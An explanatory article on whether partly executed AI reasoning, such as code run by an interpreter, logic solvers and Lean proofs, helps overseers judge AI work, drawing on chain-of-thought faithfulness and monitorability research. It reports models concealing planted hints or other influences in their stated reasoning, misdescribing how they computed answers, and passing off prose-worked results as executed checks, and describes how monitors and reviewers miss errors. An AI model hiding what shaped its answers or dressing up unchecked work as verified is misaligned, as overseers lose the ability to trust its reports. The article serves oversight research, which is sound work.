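# Whether partly executed AI reasoning helps human and automated overseers

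## How partly executed reasoning works and what it guarantees

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually writes out some working, called a chain-of-thought, before it answers a hard question. In some systems, the model writes part of this working as computer code or formal logic, and an ordinary program (such as a Python interpreter, logic solver or proof checker) runs that part and returns a result. Such reasoning is partly executed because the program runs only some of the steps.

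Executed steps come with a guarantee that written working lacks. If the interpreter returns 12, then the code yields 12, whatever went on inside the model. But the overseers, meaning the people and AI systems that decide whether to accept the model's work, reject it or look further, have no guarantee that the model turned the question into the right code, or that the result was correctly turned back into an answer.

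### What a chain-of-thought can leave out

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm, adds up the sides and answers 30 cm. A reader can check every line but can't tell from the text whether the model reached 30 that way, because the text is itself an output, and the computation behind it happens in internal activations that the reader never sees.

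A model sometimes reaches its answer by a different method from the one it writes down. Barez and colleagues collect results from tests in which researchers planted an answer in the prompt as a hint ("the answer is C"). Models usually gave the planted answer and wrote a justification for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. A model can also write that a triangle's long side is 16, for example, and then use the correct 13 a few lines later without noting the correction. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it relied partly on something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. But when researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. These models are now old, and Barez and colleagues mention a criticism that hint tests can overstate the problem.

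Newer models still show it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) cues about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. In all 15, it did so less often when the cue came through a tool than when the same words were in the user's message. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. This is a mild concern for partly executed reasoning, where results also come back through tools, but the tools in this experiment returned things like emails and browsing histories, and models may well treat a computed number differently.

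On hard tasks, a model does some of its computation in the reasoning it writes out. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all leading models, any long enough sequence of dependent steps has to pass through the text the model writes, which serves as working memory.

Even when a model needs written reasoning to reach an answer, the text may show only some of what influenced that answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a difficult medical-diagnosis task and picked out the cases where a model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without written reasoning. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but this influence was almost never acknowledged in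 the reasoning. In the paper's example of how this can happen, a model might need the text to convert laboratory values into familiar units, then take the patient's age into account in a single internal pass without writing this down.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain-of-thought is faithful when the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Barez and colleagues break this into four conditions. Negating any step has to change the conclusion, and the conclusion has to depend on the steps and not on something else. The steps also have to include every important cause, and they should be sound. If someone inserts the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" into the triangle prompt, and the model copies it and answers 32 without mentioning where the sum came from, the written steps are not the real grounds for the answer.

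Bürger and colleagues adopt an earlier definition of monitorability as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". The monitor is usually another language model but can also be a person, and the property might be an error, cheating on a test or the influence of a hint. Monitorability therefore depends on both the overseer and the material being monitored. A security expert may spot a flaw in a trace that a layperson would miss, even though the trace is equally faithful in both cases.

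Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show that evidence of faithful reasoning does not guarantee that overseers can grade it accurately. They had DeepSeek-14B look for security holes in code and found some evidence that its stated reasoning tracked its computation. When they suppressed an internal signal associated with identifying a vulnerability, the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random signals. They then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. It matched the human grade 42% of the time, while answering "correct" every time would have matched it 53% of the time.

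The jury passed one analysis in which stray null characters would make a program reserve too little memory for a piece of text and then overflow that memory. Two human reviewers rejected it because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. The jury missed this even though it had all the information it needed to see it.

The same work has a case that runs the other way. A monitor correctly sorted answers that a hint from an authority had changed from answers it had not, while seven separate analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The faithfulness of the reasoning remained unverified. (A rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well as the monitor, so the reasoning text may have contributed nothing.)

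The two properties can also change separately within one model. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three open-weight models to reason in fewer words. They measured faithfulness by how much better a second model predicts the first one's answers to related questions after reading its reasoning. If the second model is right a fraction a₀ of the time without the reasoning and a₁ with it, the score is (a₁ − a₀)/(1 − a₀), the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible. The score fell in 11 of 15 settings, in one model from 38.4% to around 21%, mostly because the trained models had become less consistent in their answers. But monitors could still mostly tell from the shorter reasoning when a biasing cue had swayed an answer, except after very heavy compression.

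In partly executed reasoning, running the code can settle whether the reasoning is faithful, in the sense that these lines produced this result. An overseer who sees the lines may still miss what is wrong with them, and only a test on overseers can show whether they notice.

### Translation, execution, reporting

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) presents Faithful CoT, a system designed to address the faithfulness problem. In the translation step, the model turns an English question into a reasoning chain that mixes English subquestions with code. A deterministic solver, a program that always gives the same output for the same input, then runs the code and returns the answer. The solver depends on the task. For questions about family relationships, the model extracts the relations from a short story, and the solver repeatedly applies rules such as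 "a daughter's son is a grandson" until it establishes, in one example, that Vincent is Gabrielle's grandson.

In the original experiments, accuracy on a set of grade-school maths problems fell by 50.8 points when Lyu and colleagues removed the solver and had the model, OpenAI's Codex, state the answer itself. Today's models can do that kind of arithmetic unaided, so accuracy is now a weaker reason to execute the code. The argument about faithfulness still holds, because the answer still comes only from the code.

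But the answer comes only from the code. The English subquestions are comments, which the interpreter skips, and the code can be wrong even when the subquestion is right. Lyu and colleagues found this in 24 of the 100 wrong answers they inspected. A user who can't program and reads only the English is therefore reading text that was never executed. Lyu and colleagues also concede that the translation stage remains opaque, so although the code explains the result, nothing explains why the model wrote that code.

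*LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to logic puzzles. In the problem formulation stage, a language model rewrites the puzzle in a formal language. For example, "The blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes `blue_book > yellow_book`, where each name stands for a position from 1 to 5. One of four solvers, chosen to suit the type of problem, then works out what follows. A separate result interpreter, which can be a fixed rule or a language model, turns output such as `{convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3}` into "the convertible is the oldest".

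These stages are translation, execution and reporting. Faithful CoT doesn't need the reporting step because the solver's output is the answer, but a chat model that puts that output in a sentence for a user adds the step back.

Pan and colleagues write that the reasoning is "guaranteed to be faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct". If the formulation is wrong, the result still follows from the formula, so the formula is still a true account of where the result came from, but the result answers a different question.

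A model turns a question *q* into a program *z*, an interpreter turns *z* into a result *r*, and a model or a rule turns *r* into an answer *a*. The design guarantees that *r* is the output of *z*, provided that the interpreter ran and worked properly. It does not guarantee that *z* means the same as *q* or that *a* restates *r*.

Later papers draw the boundary in the same place. *FOL-Proof* (2026) argues that solvers move the problem of wrong reasoning into translation more than they remove it. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a system that turns English requirements into a logic of events over time, can guarantee that a formula is satisfiable and non-trivial, but not that it captures what the writer meant. At the output end, *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) observes that pipelines like Logic-LM assume, without measuring, that the final step presents the solver's verdict correctly.

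Logic-LM also answers some questions without the solver. If a formula won't run, the model gets the solver's error message and tries again. This repairs bad grammar but can't detect a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning, such as the constraint `Dan > Eve`, which GPT-4 produced when it mixed up "above" and "below". If the formula never runs, Logic-LM falls back on ordinary chain-of-thought. On questions from the US law school admission test, only 32.6% of GPT-4's formulas ran at the first attempt and 39.8% after repairs. Most of the answers on that test therefore came with no guarantee, and an overseer who knew only that the system used a solver could not have told which ones.

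### A dose of syrup

A small calculation shows where things can go wrong. A child weighs 40 lb. The dose of a medicine is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, and the syrup holds 120 mg in every 5 ml. How many millilitres should the child get? A model might translate the question like this:

```
weight_kg = 40 * 0.4536
dose_mg   = 15 * weight_kg
volume_ml = dose_mg / 120 * 5
```

The child weighs about 18.1 kg, the dose is about 272 mg, and the program returns 11.34. The model's answer of about 11.3 ml is correct.

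Now suppose that the model overlooks the unit and writes `weight_kg = 40`. The program computes a dose of 600 mg and returns 25 ml, more than twice the proper amount. It gives no error message, because 15 times 40 is 600. An execution record, the log that the surrounding software keeps of what ran and what came back, would show that the program did return 25. To find the mistake, somebody has to go back to the question and notice that the weight is in pounds.

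In another version, the program is correct and returns 11.34, but the model then tells the user to give 13.1 ml. Here the execution record does help, but only if someone compares it with the answer. They can then see that the numbers disagree without knowing anything about medicine or units. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats this kind of match between reasoning and final output as distinct from both faithfulness and monitorability.

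The planted hints from the chain-of-thought experiments could also influence a translate-and-run system. If the prompt mentions that a colleague got 25 ml, nothing in the design stops the model from writing a program that produces 25. The answer would really come from the program, but the remark that shaped the program would go unmentioned.

### How closely the answer depends on execution

Systems differ in how much of the answer has to pass through the interpreter. Faithful CoT and Logic-LM translate the problem first and then solve it, so apart from fallbacks, the solver's output is the answer. *CPUNeSy* (2026) attributes this pattern to Logic-LM and two similar systems, LINC and SatLM.

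The drawback is that the formula must include everything relevant, even facts no human would bother to state. The 2025 survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* gives an example with the rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and the fact that Harry read *Walden*. The solver returns "uncertain" when asked whether Harry gained knowledge, because the translation left out that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book.

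A looser arrangement lets the model reason in prose and optionally run code. Free tool-using models work this way, after training that rewards them for the final answer. Given the syrup question, such a model might run the whole program, convert the pounds in prose and run only the division, or run nothing. If it runs code, it receives the result and continues writing, and it may use the result or ignore it. The guarantee covers the lines that ran, and it extends to the answer only if the prose that follows uses the result without changing it.

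*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) falls somewhere between the two. The model writes a program, and Python runs it line by line. When Python can't run a line, the model predicts what the line would have returned, and Python carries on from there. This lets the method handle tasks that nobody knows how to program. To count the fruit in a list of an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums, the program calls a function `is_fruit` that doesn't exist. The model supplies True or False for each object, and Python adds up the fruit to get 7. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that language models of the time found difficult, the method scored 84%, 12 points above chain-of-thought. Systems that required every line to run were at a particular disadvantage on such tasks, since hardly anyone could write working code to decide whether a phrase is sarcastic.

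The mixture is awkward for an overseer because simulated and executed lines update the same variables, and a guessed value looks just like a computed one unless something marks the difference, as colour does in the paper's figures. The model also takes over a line after any error, including one caused by a plain bug. If the syrup program began with `weight_kg = to_kg("40 lb")` and nobody had defined `to_kg`, Python would fail on that line and the model would fill in a number. That number might be 18.1, which is correct, or 40, and the remaining lines would process either one accurately.

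### The question in dispute

People disagree about whether this partial guarantee helps overseers tell good work from bad. Some argue that execution leaves overseers less to check, since they don't have to redo the arithmetic and can concentrate on the unit conversion and the final figure. Critics answer that the guarantee gives false reassurance, because a program that ran without errors makes 25 ml look like a verified dose. Others expect models that use tools freely to replace the constrained designs altogether, which would leave few overseers with such a guarantee.

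## The case that execution leaves overseers less to check

The argument that execution helps overseers goes back at least to Creswell and Shanahan's *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022). The two DeepMind researchers complained that when a model gives only an answer, users can't see its assumptions or steps, so they can't verify the answer or find the source of an error. They wrote that a proper reasoning trace "enables the user to spot mistakes the model may have made" and to judge whether the conclusion is well grounded.

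They defined each step of such a trace as some selected statements and one statement inferred from them. The trace is connected if every selected statement comes either from the material supplied with the question or from an earlier inference. A connected trace is valid if each inference follows logically from the statements selected for it. Someone who doubts the conclusion of a valid trace therefore needs to examine only the supplied statements, since everything else follows from them.

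Creswell and Shanahan built a system around this definition. One language model picks statements by their number in the supplied text, which stops it from inventing facts. A second model draws an inference from those statements without being given the question, so it can't work backwards from a convenient answer. When asked how to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport, the system selects the statements that runways are pathways for airplanes and that more pathways usually mean less congestion, and concludes that the airport should add runways. A reader can see at once which statements the answer rests on, and may well question whether the rule about pathways holds for airports.

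The design ensures that the steps are connected, but the second model can still draw a bad inference, and Creswell and Shanahan guarantee valid traces only if it doesn't. In partly executed reasoning, an interpreter or solver makes some of these inferences, so those steps no longer need that assumption. The argument that traces help overseers is therefore stronger today than when Creswell and Shanahan made it. Their experiments measured the accuracy of answers and the quality of traces, but didn't test the benefit to users.

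### Explanations that a second system can run

Yang (2026), in *TRUE*, turns the idea into a test by calling an explanation trustworthy if an independent executor can recover the correct answer from its steps alone, without seeing the original problem. Each step of such an "executable explanation" specifies an operation, its variables and a short description, but the steps may not reveal intermediate values or the final answer. In the experiments, the executor used a language model to interpret the steps and conventional programs, such as arithmetic solvers, to carry out the operations.

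Yang ran the test on 200 questions from each of six benchmarks, with GPT-4o-mini writing the explanations under four styles of prompt. Yang mainly measured the share of the model's correct answers that the blind executor could also reach. This share averaged 98.1% for grade-school maths problems and 95.4% for competition maths, but 38.5% for HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several documents. It also varied with the style of prompt. On a set of hard reasoning puzzles, it was 95.8% when the model reasoned step by step and 45.7% when it first wrote a plan. Across seven models on competition maths, the share ranged from 90.1% for GPT-4.1-nano to 99.5% for Qwen3.5-Plus.

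These results suggest that explanations of calculations usually contain everything needed to repeat the calculation, so a reviewer can work from the steps without guessing what the model left out. Explanations of factual answers often lack what a reviewer would need to reproduce the answer, because the steps can't contain the facts.

The test is less helpful for finding mistakes. If the explanation for the syrup dose left out the conversion from pounds to kilograms, the executor would return 25 ml and could not detect the error, because it is not given the question. The explanation would still fail Yang's definition, but only because the experimenter already knows the right answer, which an overseer in ordinary use does not. When GPT-4o-mini got a competition maths problem wrong, blind execution reached the right answer only 1.7% of the time.

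### Where the saved attention can go

The argument is that overseers don't need to review steps run by a deterministic program, because the execution record shows what the program returned and a second look could only confirm it. They can therefore spend all their limited review time where an error can still occur, namely in the translation, any steps the model did in prose, and the report.

Some results also come with a certificate, which is evidence that anyone can check without trusting whoever produced it. For example, the factors 83 and 97 show that 8,051 is not a prime number. Finding them takes some searching, but anyone can check them with one multiplication. The blog post *Designing Decision-Making Systems to Help Trust Their Answers* compares a certificate to a US tax return, which shows how the amount owed was calculated. The taxpayer may have searched through much of the tax code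 for the best strategy, but an auditor needs only the few rules that the return uses. Showing that one answer is correct is also often much easier than showing that a system will never give a wrong one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a piece of reasoning has ten steps, that the model gets each one wrong 2% of the time, and that the errors are independent. The reasoning then goes wrong 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3% of the time. If an interpreter runs seven of the steps, only three can fail, and the error rate drops to 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%.

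Translation can also fail. If it fails with probability *t*, the reasoning goes wrong with probability 1 − (1 − *t*) × 0.98³. The gain disappears when *t* reaches 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13.2%, because the translation is then as likely to fail as the seven steps it replaced, taken together.

| Arrangement (illustrative) | Reasoning goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Model does all ten steps | 18.3% |
| Seven steps executed, translation never fails | 5.9% |
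| Seven steps executed, translation fails 5% of the time | 10.6% |
| Seven steps executed, translation fails 13.2% of the time | 18.3% |
| Seven steps executed, translation fails 20% of the time | 24.7% |

The table leaves out the overseer, who is central to the argument. In the last row, execution has made things worse. If a reviewer checks only the translation and catches three out of four failures, 5% of translations are still wrong, and the overall failure rate falls from 24.7% to 10.6%. To do equally well when the model does all ten steps itself, the reviewer would have to catch about 44% of the errors across all ten. Which is easier depends on how hard it is to spot a bad translation, and on whether reviewers use the time they save to look for one.

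These assumptions overstate the benefit of execution in two ways. First, current models rarely make mistakes on the steps an interpreter takes over. If the model got each of those seven steps wrong only 0.1% of the time, together they would add just 0.7 percentage points to the risk, and a translation that failed more often than that would cancel the gain. Second, errors tend to cluster, because one misreading of the question can spoil several steps. At the same error rate per step, clustered errors would make the ten-step reasoning go wrong less than 18.3% of the time, leaving fewer failures for execution to prevent.

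### What a proof checker leaves to the reader

Mathematics is where the argument works best. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Here is a very small theorem in it:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := Even.add ha hb
```

The text before `:=` is the statement that the sum of two even natural numbers is even, and the text after it is the proof. This proof is only a few words long, but even if it ran to a million lines, the reader would only need to read the statement and look up what `Even` means.

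That job still matters. Suppose someone added the condition `(h : a < a)` to the statement. No number is smaller than itself, so the theorem would apply to nothing. Lean would still accept it, along with a proof that the sum is odd, because anything follows from an impossible condition. A Lean file can also introduce its own axioms, so a reader has to check what the proof assumes.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code called the kernel checks each Lean proof. The kernel can have bugs, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. A Lean proof is therefore a full certificate, because a sceptic can run it through a different checker.

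noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a 2026 release that includes a file listing twelve main results, with the exact name of each formal statement and the axioms it relies on. Someone checking the translation into Lean can read those twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

Reading the statement can also show that less was proved than claimed. In May 2026, the company Logical Intelligence told a mathematician that its system had translated into Lean an entire AI-written paper with a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős. The mathematician, quoted in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, looked at the code with a colleague and found that it proved the counterexample only on the assumption that a certain deep theorem of number theory holds. This was a real achievement, and mathematicians accept the theorem, but Lean had not checked the theorem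 itself.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, argues that AI-written Lean code carries an important signal but that readers need to run some tests on it first. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. About 45% of them included some Lean code, and in many cases nobody had yet run those tests systematically. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers, none of which had a Lean version, because of a sign error. A sign error in a proof is the sort of mistake that a proof checker catches, so the retractions fit the view that execution helps overseers, although three are too few to compare papers with and without Lean code.

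### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Two results from the following weeks show how the work is divided for major theorems. The first concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of clauses with three variables each can be true. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that there is some number *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*), where *n* is the number of variables. Computer scientists had used it for decades to argue that other problems are hard.

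An OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the model found the proof on 16 October and OpenAI checked it in Lean the next day. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on Computational Complexity, gives the new algorithm's running time as 2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)), up to a polynomial factor. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually drops below any fixed positive *c*, and the hypothesis is false. Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards.

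Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". He could reach that conclusion without working through the argument, which is roughly the saving of effort that the hopeful view predicts. He also had evidence besides the Lean check, since two other researchers had already posted simpler proofs.

Readers still had to check whether the formal statement meant what it should. A function in Lean has no running time, so a theorem about fast algorithms has to define a machine and what counts as a single step. A careless definition that let the machine compute anything in one step would make the theorem trivial. Readers also had to compare the Lean theorem with the paper because, as Fortnow notes, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound. That bound is enough to refute the hypothesis, but anyone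 who quotes the paper's exact running time is relying on the written proof.

Fortnow points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for the Traveling Salesman problem, because converting that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. No checker would have stopped a press release from misstating what followed from the result.

OpenAI also arranged for three researchers to study the proof: Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who first proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams, a prominent doubter. They wrote that their involvement should not be taken as certification. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo said he expected AI to do most of the solving while humans verify and explain, at least until the following year. A proof checker also does much of the verifying, but it helps little with explaining.

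### VP ≠ VNP

The determinant of a two-by-two matrix is *ad* − *bc*, and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger matrices the two still differ only in their signs. Yet there is a fast method for computing the determinant, but nobody had found one for the permanent. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists if a computation can use only additions and multiplications. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that he was right.

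According to Anthropic's bound, which Fortnow gives in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), computing the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix takes at least 2^(Ω((log *n*)^(4/3))) operations. No polynomial number of operations is enough, because *n*^*k* equals 2^(*k* log *n*), and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows *k* log *n* for any fixed *k*.

A Claude model found a proof of VP ≠ VNP and produced both a written version and a Lean version. The written proof takes up 70 pages, and the Lean version has 324 files and about 73,000 lines, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's documentation: "No human mathematician has checked the proof." But the proof had passed three independently written checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily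 důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that the Lean versions certify OpenAI's and Anthropic's proofs to a level well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

According to NDTV, Anthropic's documentation also warns that Lean checks the statements in the formal files but can't establish that those statements capture everything in the paper. For example, Valiant's conjecture is about circuits, which can reuse an intermediate result any number of times. If the formal definition had left out reuse, the theorem would have covered only a weaker kind of computation. Lean also can't prevent a reader from misreading the title of Anthropic's paper, "VP ≠ VNP over every field", as a claim about the permanent over every field. Aaronson describes the bounds on the permanent as holding over all fields of characteristic other than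 2. This is compatible with the title because a different polynomial separates VP from VNP in characteristic 2, where plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute.

Aaronson expects people to seize on places where the Lean code differs slightly from the written version and declare the proofs false. He is right that this would be a bad argument. The formal theorem still holds despite such a difference, as it did with the weaker bound for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But the difference affects which theorem the reader can rely on, so it is still worth checking.

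### Short statements and agreed definitions

The Riemann Hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with Claude in November 2026, is an even more favourable case. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read. But Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and experts with no stake in the proof had reviewed that translation into Lean. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that the people who verified the proof first confirmed that it proved exactly this statement. They declared full confidence in the proof a day after the announcement.

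Several features of these theorems make the reduction in checking unusually large. Their statements are much shorter than their proofs, and the field agreed long ago on what the terms mean. They are also famous, so hundreds of specialists will read the same few lines, and one of them is likely to notice a mistake. Most readers first want to know whether the theorem is true, and the checker is much less useful to those who want to understand why. When OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another well-known problem in complexity theory, Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, noted that it came with a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had understood it yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for many years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

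Everyday uses of AI mostly lack these features. The program for the syrup dose has three lines, and reading them carefully takes about as long as doing the calculation by hand. The person who asked is probably its only reader, and the next user will ask something else, so each translation has to be checked separately. Many questions also depend on words without an agreed definition. A program can work out how much of a deposit a landlord must return, but someone first has to decide whether a scratched floor counts as ordinary wear.

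Jobs in which the same rules apply to many cases, such as payroll, tax and benefit calculations, fall between these extremes. *Designing Decision-Making Systems to Help Trust Their Answers* argues for systems in which experts can examine every rule before anyone uses the system, and each answer comes with a trace of the rules behind it. One careful review of the rules then covers thousands of answers. Overseers still need to check the facts of each case, because every trace ends in facts that the system takes as given. The post's example system values start-ups, and the facts it takes as given include the work history on a founder's LinkedIn profile.

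Certificates also help only when there is time to respond to a failed check. If a checker rejects an answer, the overseer knows not to use it but has nothing to put in its place. A mathematician can wait for another attempt, but the post's counterexample is an aircraft flying itself through difficult weather, which must constantly make new decisions and may have no safe default while the system tries again.

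## The case that partial guarantees give false reassurance

Critics of partial guarantees mostly accept that interpreters are reliable, but they argue that overseers usually need to know whether an answer is right or an action was wise, rather than what a program returned. A run without errors can make overseers too confident about both. Three independent arguments support this conclusion. First, the guarantee depends on a condition that is hard to check. Second, labels such as "executed" or "verified" may lead reviewers to check less carefully the steps that the labels don't cover. Third, harmful code also runs exactly as written.

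### The condition is the hard part

Pan and colleagues promised faithful reasoning only if the model has formulated the problem correctly. Formulating it correctly is most of the difficulty for a current model, which will almost never get 15 times 40 wrong but might overlook that the 40 is in pounds.

Formal verification of software also gives only a partial guarantee. A verifier checks a program against a specification, a formal statement of what the program should do, and somebody has to write that statement. *DafnyCert* (2026) describes how researchers found faults in the specifications of three formally verified distributed systems. They then wrote a small patch that disabled protection against handling the same request twice. The patched system still passed verification because the specification didn't rule out the bug.

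The same thing happens when AI agents do the work. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had agents write security software in SPARK, a programming language built for proof, and the prover established all 49,280 claims it had to check. But the agent had swapped two fields when deriving keys for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The proofs still succeeded, and the connection seemed to open normally until the first encrypted packet failed against an independent SSH program. Nobody had specified the order of the fields, so no proof covered it. For the SSH module, the prover had shown only that the code was free of run-time errors such as overflows, much less than most people would understand by "verified".

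Models can also write specifications that are too weak. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3 Codex had to state that paired numbers share no common factor, but its specification only checked that they weren't both even. A program that wrongly paired 3 and 6 could therefore pass verification. A second translation can expose some of these errors. *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in Chinese, combines independent translations by two models with audits and human review, but notes that both models may have misread a puzzle in the same way.

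A run can meet the condition and still be nearly worthless as a check. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) describes models that do the solver's job in their written reasoning, by trying values and ruling them out, and then write the answer into a program. In the syrup example, the model could work out the dose in prose and submit the single line `volume_ml = 11.34`. The interpreter would return 11.34 and the execution record would be accurate, but the interpreter would have checked none of the arithmetic. Settling some values beforehand can be harmless or even necessary, so an overseer has to look at how much the program had left to compute.

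### What people read into a label

The padlock in a web browser guarantees that the connection to a website is secure, but not that the website is honest. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark found that only 11% of 1,880 American Chrome users understood it that way. About 74% thought it meant that the website was secure, and 51% that it was safe to enter data there. The researchers also showed people an unfamiliar online shop, with or without the padlock. 74% would probably have gone ahead with their order when the padlock was there, compared with 50% when it wasn't. Some of that gap may come from people who are used to the padlock and find its absence alarming.

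Labels also change how people see unlabelled items. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues asked 1,568 people which news headlines they would consider sharing. With no labels, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When most of the false headlines were stamped "FALSE", people would consider sharing 36.2% of the unstamped false ones, and 38.3% of participants took a missing stamp to mean that someone had checked the headline and found it true. An interface that shows a red error message whenever code crashes could similarly lead people to assume that the 25 ml dose was checked and found correct, because it produces no error message. The effect may be small, though. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan labelled some AI-generated images in a German survey, and the effect on unlabelled images was only about a fifth of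 the effect on labelled ones.

People can also rely on a sign that an answer is checkable instead of checking it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones, and that trust fell among people who checked the citations. An execution record could have a similar effect if reviewers like having it but never open it.

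Labels can also outlast the checking behind them. *Verified, not generated* (2026) examined a university course whose AI-written study materials carried a label saying an expert had checked them. Students trusted the label largely because they knew the checker from tutorials, and the paper warns that the label could keep reassuring them after the checks had become cursory. An interpreter doesn't become less thorough over time, but a label on a whole system can still be false if the interpreter didn't run for every answer. Logic-LM, for example, fell back on ordinary chain-of-thought when its formulas wouldn't run, so a "solver-backed" badge would have been false for most of its answers on the law school test.

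It is less clear that automated overseers make this mistake. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of an item after planting a wrong code in the conversation. The model adopted the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when it arrived as a tool result and in none of 22 when it appeared in one of the model's own earlier messages. In a second run, the gap shrank to 7 of 24 against 0 of 24. When Bronder announced both records in advance and placed them in the same message, the gap disappeared, and the model adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials from the tool result and in all 60 from plain text. In a separate run, the model had a tool for looking up the true code, used it every time and never gave a wrong answer.

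### How far vigilance can fall

The ten-step calculation shows how much reviewers would have to relax to cancel the benefit of execution. Suppose again that the model gets each step wrong 2% of the time and that the translation never fails. When the model does all ten steps in ordinary text, the reasoning goes wrong 18.3% of the time. If reviewers catch 80% of these errors, 3.7% of answers are wrong when they reach the user (18.3% × 0.2).

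With seven steps executed, the reasoning goes wrong 5.9% of the time, and equally vigilant reviewers would miss errors in 1.2% of answers. If their catch rate drops to *c*, they miss errors in 5.9% × (1 − *c*) of answers. That equals 3.7%, the rate without the interpreter, when *c* is about 38%. If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors than that, users receive more wrong answers than they would have without it.

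If translation were perfect, it would be hard to believe that a label could cause a drop as big as 80% to 38%. But the threshold rises quickly once translation can fail.

| Translation fails (illustrative) | Reasoning goes wrong | Catch rate needed to match ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.9% | 38% |
| 5% of the time | 10.6% | 65% |
| 10% of the time | 15.3% | 76% |
| 13.2% of the time | 18.3% | 80% |

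The first two arguments therefore reinforce each other. If a translation fails 10% of the time, almost any loss of attention by reviewers is too much.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers of AI-written code become less attentive. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in open-source projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. If catch rates fell in the same proportion as comments, a rate of 80% would drop to about 62%. That is well above the threshold for a perfect translation but just below the threshold for one that fails 5% of the time.

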